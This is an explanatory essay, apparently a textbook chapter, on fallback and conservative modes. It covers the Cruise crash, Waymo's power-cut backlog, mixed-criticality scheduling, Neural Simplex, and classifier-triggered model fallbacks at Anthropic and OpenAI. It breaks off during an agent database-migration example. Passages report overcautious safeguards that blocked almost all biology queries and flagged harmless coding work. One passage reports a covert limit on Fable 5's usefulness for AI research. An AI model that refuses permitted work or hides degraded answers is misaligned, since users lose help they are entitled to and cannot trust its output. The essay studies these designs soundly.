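| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags the pedestrian |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a degraded state, and the taxi begins to stop again |
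| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest about 6 metres from where it first stopped |

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the collision triggered the software to choose between pulling over and staying still, based on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who was involved. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk and disruption to traffic.

In this case, the decision to pull over depended on two errors. The software had the wrong position for the pedestrian, so it classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software also determined that the taxi had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

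The fallback therefore depended on the same perception software that had just failed. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so, as Koopman points out, designers have to consider functions that are inadequate for the situation as well as parts that break.

The taxi was still for only a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to check the software's diagnosis. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the taxi had waited for them, it would have blocked a lane a little longer, but they might have prevented the dragging. Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should wait until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath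 it. He suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design its taxis to clear the lane quickly.

The crash also shows the value of accepting a second trigger. The pull-over was a conservative action, and the degraded state at 5.8 seconds interrupted it. If the system had refused further mode changes until the pull-over was complete, the taxi would have kept going and might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 30 metres. But the second trigger worked partly by luck, because it detected a problem with the wheels and not a person under the car.

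California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless operations everywhere. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said the updated collision detection would have kept the taxi where it was.

### Whether stopping is always safe

If the Cruise vehicle had stayed still after it first stopped, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. A rule that a vehicle in doubt should always stop and stay still is also simple and needs little information, but it is not safe for every system. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a delivery robot that stops halfway across a road is still in the path of traffic.

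The industry's name for the stopped state, "minimal risk condition", makes it sound safer than it is. Koopman explains that the standard behind the term, SAE J3016, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has long proposed adding a minimum requirement to the definition. He writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that can reach safety by itself.

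Cruise's scheme matched the type of stop to the severity of the fault. A car with a moderate fault would pull over. A car with a more serious fault would slow down gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. Only a car that had completely lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane. This order makes sense when a sensor or computer fails in traffic, but it can be wrong after a collision, when any movement may injure someone.

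The length of a stop also matters. A vehicle that stops for five seconds after a collision does little harm and gives people time to look, but one that stands in a junction for half an hour may hold up an ambulance. A better rule is to stop when braking is safe, use the time to check the surroundings, and have a plan for leaving the road if help does not come. Even that rule can fail if hundreds of vehicles stop at once.

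### Waymo: a cautious protocol during a city-wide power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and sometimes also request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

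Waymo's cars requested confirmation when they had low confidence about crossing at a dark traffic signal. Waymo had introduced this check "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. The check relied on the assumption that someone would answer quickly, which had been true when the fleet was small. In December, that assumption failed because one event affected many cars at once.

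Waymo paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to update its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

If the cars drive more decisively, they should send fewer requests for confirmation, but people will then check fewer of their decisions. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the waiting times or how often a person's answer changed what a car did. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the confirmations prevented any accidents or whether the company can safely drop them. The account also comes from Waymo itself, whereas the evidence on Air France 447 comes from an official investigation.

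### When every vehicle needs help at once

This kind of fallback can collapse quickly, even when it seems well staffed. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each make one request every five hours, and each request takes a person 2 minutes. The fleet then makes 200 requests an hour, which keeps about 7 staff busy on average. If the requests are independent, 15 staff are enough about 99.8% of the time, so a company with 20 on duty seems to have plenty in reserve.

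Then the power fails, and each vehicle needs help 6 times an hour. Answering all 6,000 requests without delay would keep 200 people busy.

Suppose there are only 20 operators, and each vehicle can drive for 8 minutes before it needs another 2 minutes of help. The operators can answer 10 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer once every 100 minutes. It drives for 8 of those minutes, spends 2 with an operator and waits for 90.

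| Staff on duty | Vehicles moving | Vehicles waiting | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 900 | 90 minutes |
| 50 | 200 | 750 | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 800 | 0 | None |

With 20 people, more than enough on an ordinary day, nine-tenths of the fleet is stopped and waiting. The table is optimistic because it assumes that requests arrive evenly and that waiting vehicles do not block each other. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

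Scheduling analysis avoids this mistake because it allows for all the critical tasks overrunning at once. *Incorporating Robustness and Resilience into Mixed-Criticality Scheduling Theory* (Baruah and Burns, 2019) states this requirement explicitly.

By the same standard, the company should be ready for all 1,000 vehicles in the fleet to request help at once. If each needed an immediate answer, the company would need 1,000 people on duty. A processor can meet the scheduling requirement because it runs a fixed set of tasks and can drop the less critical ones to make room. A company can move some staff from other work, but probably not hundreds within a few minutes.

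The alternative is a fallback that does not depend on a shared resource. If each vehicle can leave the road and park without asking anyone, a staff shortage delays passengers instead of blocking junctions. But hundreds of vehicles pulling over in one district may run out of kerb space, and tow trucks, depots and the mobile network are shared too. Smith points out that if the power cut had brought down all wireless communications, no car could have received remote help.

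When people have to be involved, one decision can sometimes serve many cars. A thousand cars stuck at 50 dark junctions may need 50 decisions instead of 1,000. But a wrong decision would then affect every car at that junction, so the company might try it on one car first and watch the result.

A fleet can also reduce demand before the queue grows. When requests rise well above their usual rate, the dispatch system could stop accepting new rides and keep vehicles out of the affected area, which is similar to shedding low-criticality tasks. This works best when it is automatic, because the people who would otherwise decide are likely to be busy with the same emergency. Waymo similarly spread the demand for road space over time by returning its vehicles to depots in waves.

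### Fallbacks that hardly ever run

In all three cases, the fallback had seldom or never run under the conditions in which it failed. Ordinary operation is a poor way to find such flaws. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of driving five million miles without such a collision is 61% to 95%, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the pull-over was safe.

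After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find when the fault could recur. It could have used the same methods before the crash, but only if somebody had thought to consider a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who used terms such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. He warns against letting developers' sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering.

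Procedures for people also deteriorate without practice. Cruise had a written plan for responding to serious incidents, but according to at least one employee, staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular rehearsals.

Burns and Davis want the switch to happen almost never. That is acceptable if the switch has been proven to work, because the proof holds however rarely the switch is used. Without a proof, a fallback needs a record of successful use. A fallback that runs once a week would take almost six years to collect the 300 successes needed to support a failure rate below about 1%.

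Deliberate drills are faster. A delivery company could make its robots stop at random times and wait on the kerb for an operator, where a failure would only delay a parcel, or it could send simulated requests to its remote staff until a queue starts to grow. Each drill disrupts some service and tests only the conditions it reproduces. The smaller power cuts that Waymo handled successfully were in effect drills, but none was large enough to show that requests to remote staff could back up.

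## Tolerating small violations and returning to normal operation

Every mode change can go wrong, so a system should not switch over a trivial fault or stay in conservative mode long after the fault has passed. The 2011 scheduling rule drops every low-criticality task as soon as one critical job runs slightly longer than expected, and its analysis does not cover a return to normal operation.

Baruah and Burns attribute the problem to the theory's focus on verifying systems before use, which gives designers no reason to make schedulers treat a tiny overrun differently from a huge one.

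*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Achieving Resilience in Mixed-Criticality Systems*, by Papadopoulos, Bini and colleagues, argues that minor deviations should cause no more than minor losses of performance. In its example, a critical task typically needs 3 units of processor time in every 30, but might need 18. Two low-criticality tasks use 20% and 30% of the processor. The 2011 rule stops both of them when a critical job needs 3.1 units, even though the processor has enough spare time for the job to run for 12 units without affecting either.

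### Robustness and resilience

*Robust Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Burns, Davis and colleagues, 2018) proposes increasingly severe responses as the number of overruns grows. After a few overruns, every task still gets full service. After a few more, some tasks skip one job each, which a well-designed control task can tolerate by holding its last command longer. If the overruns continue, low-criticality tasks get reduced service, for instance by running less often. The last resort is to restart or shut down.

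Robustness covers full service and the occasional skipped job, because neither should affect the quality of what the system does. Resilience is the ability to keep providing reduced but acceptable service when faults are too severe to handle by occasionally skipping a job.

Two systems can pass the same safety test and differ in robustness. Suppose three jobs arrive together and must finish within 10 units of time. A low-criticality job needs 4 units, and two critical jobs typically need 1 and 3 but might need 3 and 5. If either critical job overruns, the total is 10 and every job is on time. If both overrun, the total is 12 and the low-criticality job is late. So this system tolerates one overrun at full service. If the two maximums were 2 and 6 instead, the critical jobs would still need at most 8 units between them, and the system would still pass the standard test. But an overrun by the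 longer job could bring the total to 11, so the system couldn't guarantee full service after even one overrun.

### Guaranteeing a number of overruns at full service

Burns and colleagues extend the response-time formulas so that a designer can choose a number $F$ of overruns that the system must absorb before it sheds anything. The response time in normal mode becomes

$$R_i^{F} = C_i(LO) + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i^{F}}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j(LO) + X_i(F)$$

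The new term $X_i(F)$ is the extra work from the overruns. To find it, the engineer lists every critical job that could run in this time at task $i$'s priority or higher, subtracts each job's typical-case estimate from its guaranteed bound, and adds up the $F$ largest differences. The formula for the mode change stays the same except that $R_i^{F}$ replaces $R_i^{LO}$, because low-criticality tasks now run longer before the switch.

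Their worked example has three tasks, which on a robot might be steering, mapping and a battery check, in that order of priority. Steering is critical and typically needs 1 unit of time in every 5, but might need 4. Mapping has low criticality and needs 4 units in every 20. The battery check is critical and typically needs 1 unit in every 30, but might need 2. The table shows the battery check's response times, which must not exceed 30.

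| Overruns tolerated before shedding | Battery check, no mode change | Battery check, during a mode change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 14 | 30 |
| 3 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 27 | **over 30** |
| 4, if steering and mapping each skip a job | 21 | 22 |

This system can tolerate three overruns without skipping any jobs, whereas under the 2011 rule, mapping would have stopped at the first. A fourth overrun is safe only if steering and mapping each skip a job. They can't do this repeatedly, so until both can skip again, a fourth overrun switches the system straight into conservative mode.

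At run time the scheduler only has to count overruns, and it resets the count when the processor has no work left. It keeps one count for all critical tasks because one cause can affect several tasks at once. For example, an invalid sensor reading may make many tasks run their error-handling code.

To tolerate overruns, the designer must reserve time for them, even though they may never happen. Burns and colleagues generated 1,000 random task sets at each level of load. When the tasks took up 80% of the processor by their typical-case estimates, about 60% of the sets passed the standard test. Only about 38% passed when the system also had to absorb two overruns at full service. Allowing tasks to skip jobs reduced this loss substantially.

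The designer also has to choose between the two kinds of robustness. One generated system with 20 tasks could absorb 2 overruns at full service and a total of 24 if tasks skipped jobs. It could instead absorb 12 at full service, but then skipping jobs did not allow it to absorb any more.

### Trading robustness against resilience

Baruah and Burns measure the size of an overrun instead of counting overruns. If a critical job runs for no more than $\rho$ times its typical-case estimate, other tasks lose no service. If it runs longer, those tasks keep a share $\psi$ of their normal service. Baruah and Burns call $\rho$ robustness and $\psi$ resilience.

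In their example, the critical job starts with half the processor, and the two low-criticality tasks share the other half. When the job has used $3\rho$ units, $6\rho$ units of time have passed. It may still need $18 - 3\rho$ units, and $30 - 6\rho$ units of time remain before its deadline, so from then on it needs a share of

$$\frac{18-3\rho}{30-6\rho} = \frac{6-\rho}{10-2\rho}$$

The other tasks get the rest of the processor. Dividing that by the half they normally have gives

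$$\psi = \frac{4-\rho}{5-\rho}$$

| Critical job runs at most this long before others lose service | Robustness | Service the others keep afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 | 75% |
| 6 units | 2 | 67% |
| 9 units | 3 | 50% |
| 12 units | 4 | 0% |

The longer the system waits before reducing service, the more it has to cut. A designer can also reduce service in steps. In this system, the other tasks can have full service until the critical job has used 6 units, 80% service until it has used 15, and none after that. The calculation assumes that tasks can run side by side on fixed fractions of a processor, which real schedulers only approximate.

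Both methods work because the harm from a single overrun has a known limit. The same is true of some errors made by learned components. Suppose a robot's position estimate is usually within 10 centimetres of the truth, and a second sensor keeps the error below 30. If the robot always stays 30 centimetres from the kerb, it can tolerate any number of errors between those limits. Misreading a red light as green has no such limit on the harm it can cause, so a robot leaving the kerb cannot safely tolerate even one such error.

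### Waiting for the work to clear

Even a system that tolerates small violations will sometimes switch to its conservative mode, and it then needs a way to return to normal operation. Burns and Davis observed in 2022 that in most papers, the system can move to a higher criticality mode but not back to a lower one.

The simplest rule for returning to normal operation is to wait for an idle instant, when every job that arrived earlier has finished. No backlog remains at that point, so low-criticality tasks can restart as if the system had just been turned on. But a busy processor may take a long time to reach an idle instant, and a group of processors may never all be idle at once.

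A staged return avoids the second problem. The scheduler works down the priority levels, waiting at each until that level has no unfinished jobs, and restores the low-criticality tasks after the lowest. Suppose one processor runs a high-priority task from time 0 to 6 and again from 8 to 14, while another runs a lower-priority task from 5 to 9 and again from 13 to 17. At least one processor is busy throughout, but the first high-priority job finishes at time 6 and the first lower-priority job at time 9, so the system can return to normal mode at 9. The second high-priority job is still running then, but it started after the earlier job at its level had finished.

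### The bailout protocol

On a single processor, the system can often return before an idle instant. Bate, Burns and Davis, in *A Bailout Protocol for Mixed Criticality Systems*, treat an overrun as a loan to a task that is "too important to fail":

1. When a critical job reaches its typical-case estimate without finishing, it borrows the difference between that estimate and its guaranteed bound. The scheduler always grants the loan and stops starting new low-criticality jobs. Jobs that have already started may finish.
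2. If another critical job overruns, its loan adds to the debt.
3. A job that finishes early repays the time it did not use.
4. When the scheduler skips a low-criticality job, that job's whole time budget goes towards the debt.
5. When the debt reaches zero, the system enters a recovery period. It returns to normal mode once the lowest-priority critical job that was still unfinished at that point is complete.
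6. If the processor reaches an idle instant while there is still a debt, the system cancels the debt and returns to normal mode immediately.

*An Enhanced Bailout Protocol for Mixed Criticality Embedded Software* (Bate, Burns and Davis, 2017) illustrates the rules with a critical job that typically needs 4 units of time but might need 10. A second critical job, with lower priority, is waiting behind it.

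| Time | Event | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The first critical job has used 4 units without finishing, and borrows 6 | 6 |
| 22 | It finishes after using the whole loan, and the second critical job starts | 6 |
| 24 | The scheduler skips a low-criticality job with a budget of 8 | 0 |
| 26 | The scheduler skips another low-criticality job, because the second critical job is unfinished | 0 |
| 30 | The second critical job finishes, and the system returns to normal mode | 0 |

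The debt remains at time 22 because the overrun has delayed all the other work by 6 units, and finishing the job doesn't remove that delay. The recovery period is also necessary, because if the scheduler had run the 4-unit job that arrived at time 26, the second critical job would have finished at 34 and missed its deadline of 32.

If the first critical job had needed only 7 units, it would have given back 3 of the 6 units it borrowed, and the system would have returned to normal mode by time 27. Waiting for an idle instant would have kept the system in conservative mode until time 54, and it would have lost two more low-criticality jobs. The bailout protocol never takes longer to return to normal mode than waiting for an idle instant, and any system that passes the simple response-time test keeps its guarantee for critical tasks.

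### How much time the return rules save

In the original simulations, with the processor 90% loaded, 0.039% of low-criticality jobs never ran when the system waited for an idle instant, compared with 0.024% under the bailout protocol. Combining the protocol with switching thresholds raised in advance, as far as the safety test allowed, cut the figure to 0.014%.

Under the revised rule from 2022, which delays the switch, the system leaves conservative mode when a critical job finishes and no other unfinished critical job has passed its normal-mode response time. Bate and colleagues measured the time systems spent in conservative mode under each rule as a percentage of the time under the original rule with an idle-instant return.

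| Return rule | Periods typical of cars and aircraft | Irregular periods |
|---|---|---|
| Idle instant | 100% | 100% |
| Bailout protocol | 36.9% | 78.4% |
| Revised 2022 rule | 1.7% | 4.1% |

The bailout protocol helps less with irregular periods because jobs then arrive more evenly, so idle instants come sooner even without it. With periods typical of cars and aircraft, the revised rule switched to conservative mode about 17% as often as the original rule and stayed there about a tenth as long each time.

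In all these simulations, each critical job had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of overrunning. This models rare timing faults reasonably well, but it leaves out any cause that persists after the system returns to normal mode.

### Chattering

Bate and colleagues can calculate the longest time a system may take to return to normal mode, but they consider this guarantee of little use because another overrun could force the system back into conservative mode almost immediately. Rapid switching between two modes is called chattering. Each switch repeats the risks of a mode change, and a system that chatters may get little useful work done in either mode.

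Suppose a robot enters conservative mode when its light sensor reads below 10 lux and returns to normal mode when the reading rises above 10. At dusk the true level stays near 10 for a while, and each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of about 1 lux. If the sensor takes one independent reading per second, about half the readings will fall on each side of the threshold, and the robot will change mode about 30 times a minute.

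One remedy is to use separate thresholds for leaving normal mode and returning to it, which engineers call hysteresis. If the robot still leaves normal mode below 10 lux but returns only above 13, then on a street lit at a steady 10 lux, noise will push a reading over the higher threshold only about once every 12 minutes. The drawback is that the robot would spend nearly the whole night on that street in conservative mode, although the light is only just enough for its network, because each return to normal mode would last only a couple of seconds.

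Another remedy is a minimum time in each mode. If every stay in conservative mode lasts at least a minute, the robot can't enter that mode more than 60 times an hour, however noisy the sensor is. A minimum time in normal mode is more dangerous because it could block a switch that the robot needs to avoid a collision, so designers should apply it only to switches that aren't needed for safety. They could also lengthen the minimum stay in conservative mode each time the robot has to go back to it, so that the robot tries to return to normal mode less and less often if a problem persists.

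### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds an automatic return to the learned controller, which is retrained while the fallback is in control.

The system can use either of two conditions for returning control to the learned controller, both stricter than requiring that the condition for switching to the fallback no longer holds. It can simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control only if no new switch would occur in that time. Alternatively, it can wait until the machine is well away from the boundary at which it would have to switch again. A poorly chosen return condition may cause chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers, but it does not make the system unsafe, because the decision module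 can still switch back to the fallback.

Their simulated rover uses the second method. It can travel at 0.8 metres per second, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stay at least 20 centimetres from obstacles. At full speed it needs 20 centimetres to stop, and the designers add 1 centimetre for the gaps between its sensors. At that speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the learned controller's next command would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. The learned controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. The extra 40 centimetres is the distance the rover covers in five control steps, or half a second.

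While the fallback drives, the learned controller runs in shadow mode, proposing commands that the rover doesn't carry out. The system simulates each proposed command for one step. If the command would take the rover to a state from which the fallback could not recover, the controller receives a large penalty in training. Otherwise, it receives a reward based on performance.

In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the controller only on the corrected version. The resulting controllers produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained on their own mistakes, with penalties, produced none. A controller trained only on corrected commands may never learn which of its own commands are dangerous.

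The rover ran from 10,000 random starting positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of those runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller without its fallback from 1,000 starting positions.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached an unrecoverable state | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |
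| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |

Retraining helped a lot in the end, but not steadily. After 20,000 updates the rover was safer but ran out of time more often, and its average score on the training objective was slightly worse than at the start.

The other main case study was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the controller has no way to remove a dose, so the fallback turns off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the controller, and the fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the fallback, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none.

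These improvements are large, but they come from simulations with known equations. The rover was also trained and tested among the same 12 obstacles, so the results are weaker evidence about how it would perform in unfamiliar surroundings. In a real vehicle, the one-step predictions would be only as accurate as the model used to make them.

### Evidence for restoring trust in a learned component

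A processor's backlog is easy to observe, and the original problem ends once the processor finishes the delayed work. But an unfamiliar environment can persist. If a bright panel next to a traffic light misleads a robot's vision network, waiting an hour doesn't make the network better at reading that light.

The monitor's alarm may still stop. Suppose it goes off at the kerb, and the fallback moves the robot back along the pavement until the panel is out of view. The images look normal again, so the robot returns to normal mode, drives to the same kerb and sets off the same alarm. This is chattering over minutes, and separate thresholds would not prevent it. The robot needs to record where the alarm occurred and require different evidence before it relies on its network there again.

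When the trigger directly measures the assumption that failed, a normal reading can be enough to justify leaving conservative mode. If a robot switched modes because its camera lens was dirty, cleaning the lens removes the cause. An alarm based on how unusual an image looks is harder to clear, because its cause may be unknown.

In that case the best evidence is a series of correct answers under the same conditions. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 95% of crossings outside the robot's envelope and 1% of those inside, so an alarm was 95 times as likely outside. Cancelling it takes equally strong evidence that the robot is inside. Suppose the network misreads 1 signal in 1,000 inside its envelope and 1 in 10 outside. A correct reading is then 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, times as likely inside, and 44 correct readings in a row outweigh the alarm. A single wrong reading is 100 times as likely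 outside, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than a second alarm. If the network misreads only 1 signal in 100 outside its envelope, the robot needs about 500 correct readings, because the error rates inside and outside are closer.

The readings must be independent, so 44 consecutive images of the same red light don't count as 44 readings. Someone also has to know the correct answer for each reading. A human operator could supply it whenever the robot asks for confirmation, but at 10 crossings an hour, one robot would need more than four hours to collect 44 readings. A fleet could collect them faster, but only if its robots faced the same kind of junction in the same lighting.

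Data gathered under the fallback is more useful for testing some components than others, depending on their job. A vision network can be tested well in shadow mode because the colour of a traffic light doesn't depend on which controller is driving. But if the fallback keeps the robot away from crossings, the data will contain no traffic lights. Steering is harder to test this way because each command changes the situation in which the controller chooses the next one. A cautious fallback drives slowly and keeps its distance, so the learned controller may propose thousands of good commands without being tested in the situations its own driving would create.

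Retraining complicates the decision further because the old network's record does not fully apply to the retrained one. By the statistical rule used earlier, the retrained pancreas controller's 1,000 successful runs support an error rate below about 0.3%, but only for patients like the simulated ones. Any monitor that relies on the network's internal features may also need recalibrating.

It therefore makes sense to give authority back gradually. The robot could first use its network's readings only to stop at red lights, then cross on a green reading if an operator agrees, and only later cross without an operator's agreement. Each stage provides evidence about whether the next is safe, while mistakes can still do little harm.

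In some environments, a system will never get enough evidence to return fully to normal operation. When Bate and colleagues raised the overrun rate until every critical job overran, almost no low-criticality jobs ran, whichever return rule the system used. A robot whose network fails every winter evening has a similar problem, and its operator has to improve the network or design a conservative mode that the business can tolerate all winter.

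## Conservative modes in language models and agents

Some language model developers already switch to a different model partway through a conversation when they no longer trust the first one to handle it. Anthropic sends certain requests to a weaker model, while OpenAI has sent certain conversations to a stronger one.

### A weaker model as the fallback

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged the model capable enough at hacking and biology to help someone cause serious damage. It therefore added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead if a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). The user sees a notice of the switch.

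In Simplex terms, Fable is the advanced controller, the classifiers are the decision module and Opus is the fallback. Nobody has proved Opus safe, but even if it completely misjudges a user's intentions, it can't give expert help beyond its abilities. This puts a rough bound on the harm it can do, estimated from capability tests.

At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. If the classifiers triggered in 4% of sessions, and one session in 1,000 was dangerous, then at least 97.5% of the sessions that triggered a classifier were harmless.

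Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier it added at the end of June flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding.

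Anthropic has since reduced the number of switches. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. *Made with Fable 5.1*, also from Anthropic, reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became.

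Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking. The classifiers still produce fewer false alarms than they did at Fable 5's launch, but they trigger more often than those on the weaker Opus 5.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and dropped the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the release. When the switch to a degraded mode is hidden, people who rely on the output can't tell a degraded answer from a normal one. Some requests about developing advanced language models now go openly to Opus 5.

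### A stronger model as the fallback

Another hazard is a bad reply to a vulnerable person. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

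The fallback changed within weeks. The 3 October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reports that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI began sending them to the faster model when the user had selected automatic routing or a model that doesn't reason at length. The conservative choice was still a model that handled distress well, but it no longer had to be one that reasons at length.

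The evidence for this fallback supports an estimate of its typical-case performance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders found that the new GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The standard is also uncertain, since clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

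OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It accepts some false alarms to catch enough of these cases, but gives no false-alarm rate. Because these cases are so rare, most alarms may be false, as with the delivery robot's crossings.

| Trigger | Fallback | Published rate |
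|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 | Under 5% of sessions |
| Fable models now: offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | About 60% fewer interventions with Fable 5.1 |
| Fable models now: much professional biology | Opus 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks after August |
| Fable models now: some development of advanced language models | Opus 5 | None |
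| Fable models now: extracting the model's reasoning | None; the request is refused | None |
| ChatGPT, September 2025: acute distress | A reasoning model | None |
| ChatGPT, October 2025: acute distress | GPT-5 Instant | None |

Whether a weaker or a stronger model is safer therefore depends on how the harm arises. A weaker model reduces the danger that a correct answer would help an attacker, but it may increase the danger of a mistaken or careless answer. The same question can carry both dangers. Someone who has swallowed a toxin and asks how it works needs the most accurate answer available, but toxicology is one of the subjects that Fable passes to a less capable model.

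ChatGPT also has a fallback that is closer to the original scheduling problem. Since March 2026, it has moved paying users from GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their usage limit. This saves computing capacity, but it isn't a reason to expect safer answers.

### Handing over and switching back

A classifier may trigger when Fable has already written part of an answer. According to *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for software developers, the fallback continues from the unfinished answer if the application displays text as the model writes it. The fallback receives only the text, without Fable's reasoning or tool requests. If the application waits for complete answers, the system leaves out the partial text and the fallback starts again.

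The first case could cause trouble for an agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks. If the application runs each tool as soon as Fable requests it, the fallback, which has no record of the request, may take over after the action has already taken effect.

The guide also warns that the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes, so each subagent (a helper agent working on part of the task) needs its own. If the fallback model is overloaded, the application receives a refusal, and Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. A refusal also arrives marked as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it.

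The companies chose different rules for switching back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a conversation in the company's apps stays with Opus until the user selects Fable again. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may then trigger the classifier again. For developers who turn on automatic fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback for about an hour. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described ChatGPT's switch as temporary and made separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

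Anthropic's rule limits chattering, but one false alarm can deprive the user of the better model for a whole conversation. Something the user never typed may trigger it, because the classifiers also check files, web pages and stored memories. Under OpenAI's rule, a false alarm affects fewer messages, but the system has to recognise the hazard again each time. That could be difficult if a person follows an alarming message with an ordinary one.

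### A database migration stopped halfway

If a system uses the wrong model for one answer, the mistake is usually easy to correct. But an agent that has been changing a company's records can leave them unusable.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's one million customer records from an old database table to a new one, in 100 equal batches that take 6 seconds each. The agent copies each batch to the new table and then deletes it from the old one, which the shop's website still uses. Halfway through batch 43, a monitor raises an alarm.

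| Response | Customers missing from the website | Time needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 420,000 | None | The current batch may be half-moved |
| Finish the current batch | 430,000 | 3 seconds | A faulty agent changes more records |
| Undo the work | None, once complete | About 4 minutes | The old table may receive damaged records |
| Ask a person | 420,000 until someone acts | Unknown | Nobody answers |

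Stopping at once is safe for the batch in progress if the agent has wrapped it in a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. The database then cancels the unfinished batch. But it has already applied the first 42 batches, so 42% of customers still can't log in.

Finishing the current batch makes sense if the alarm has nothing to do with the data, for example if the agent read a web page about malware and triggered a classifier. But if the agent has been garbling addresses, it could add another 10,000 bad records in the 3 seconds it takes to finish.

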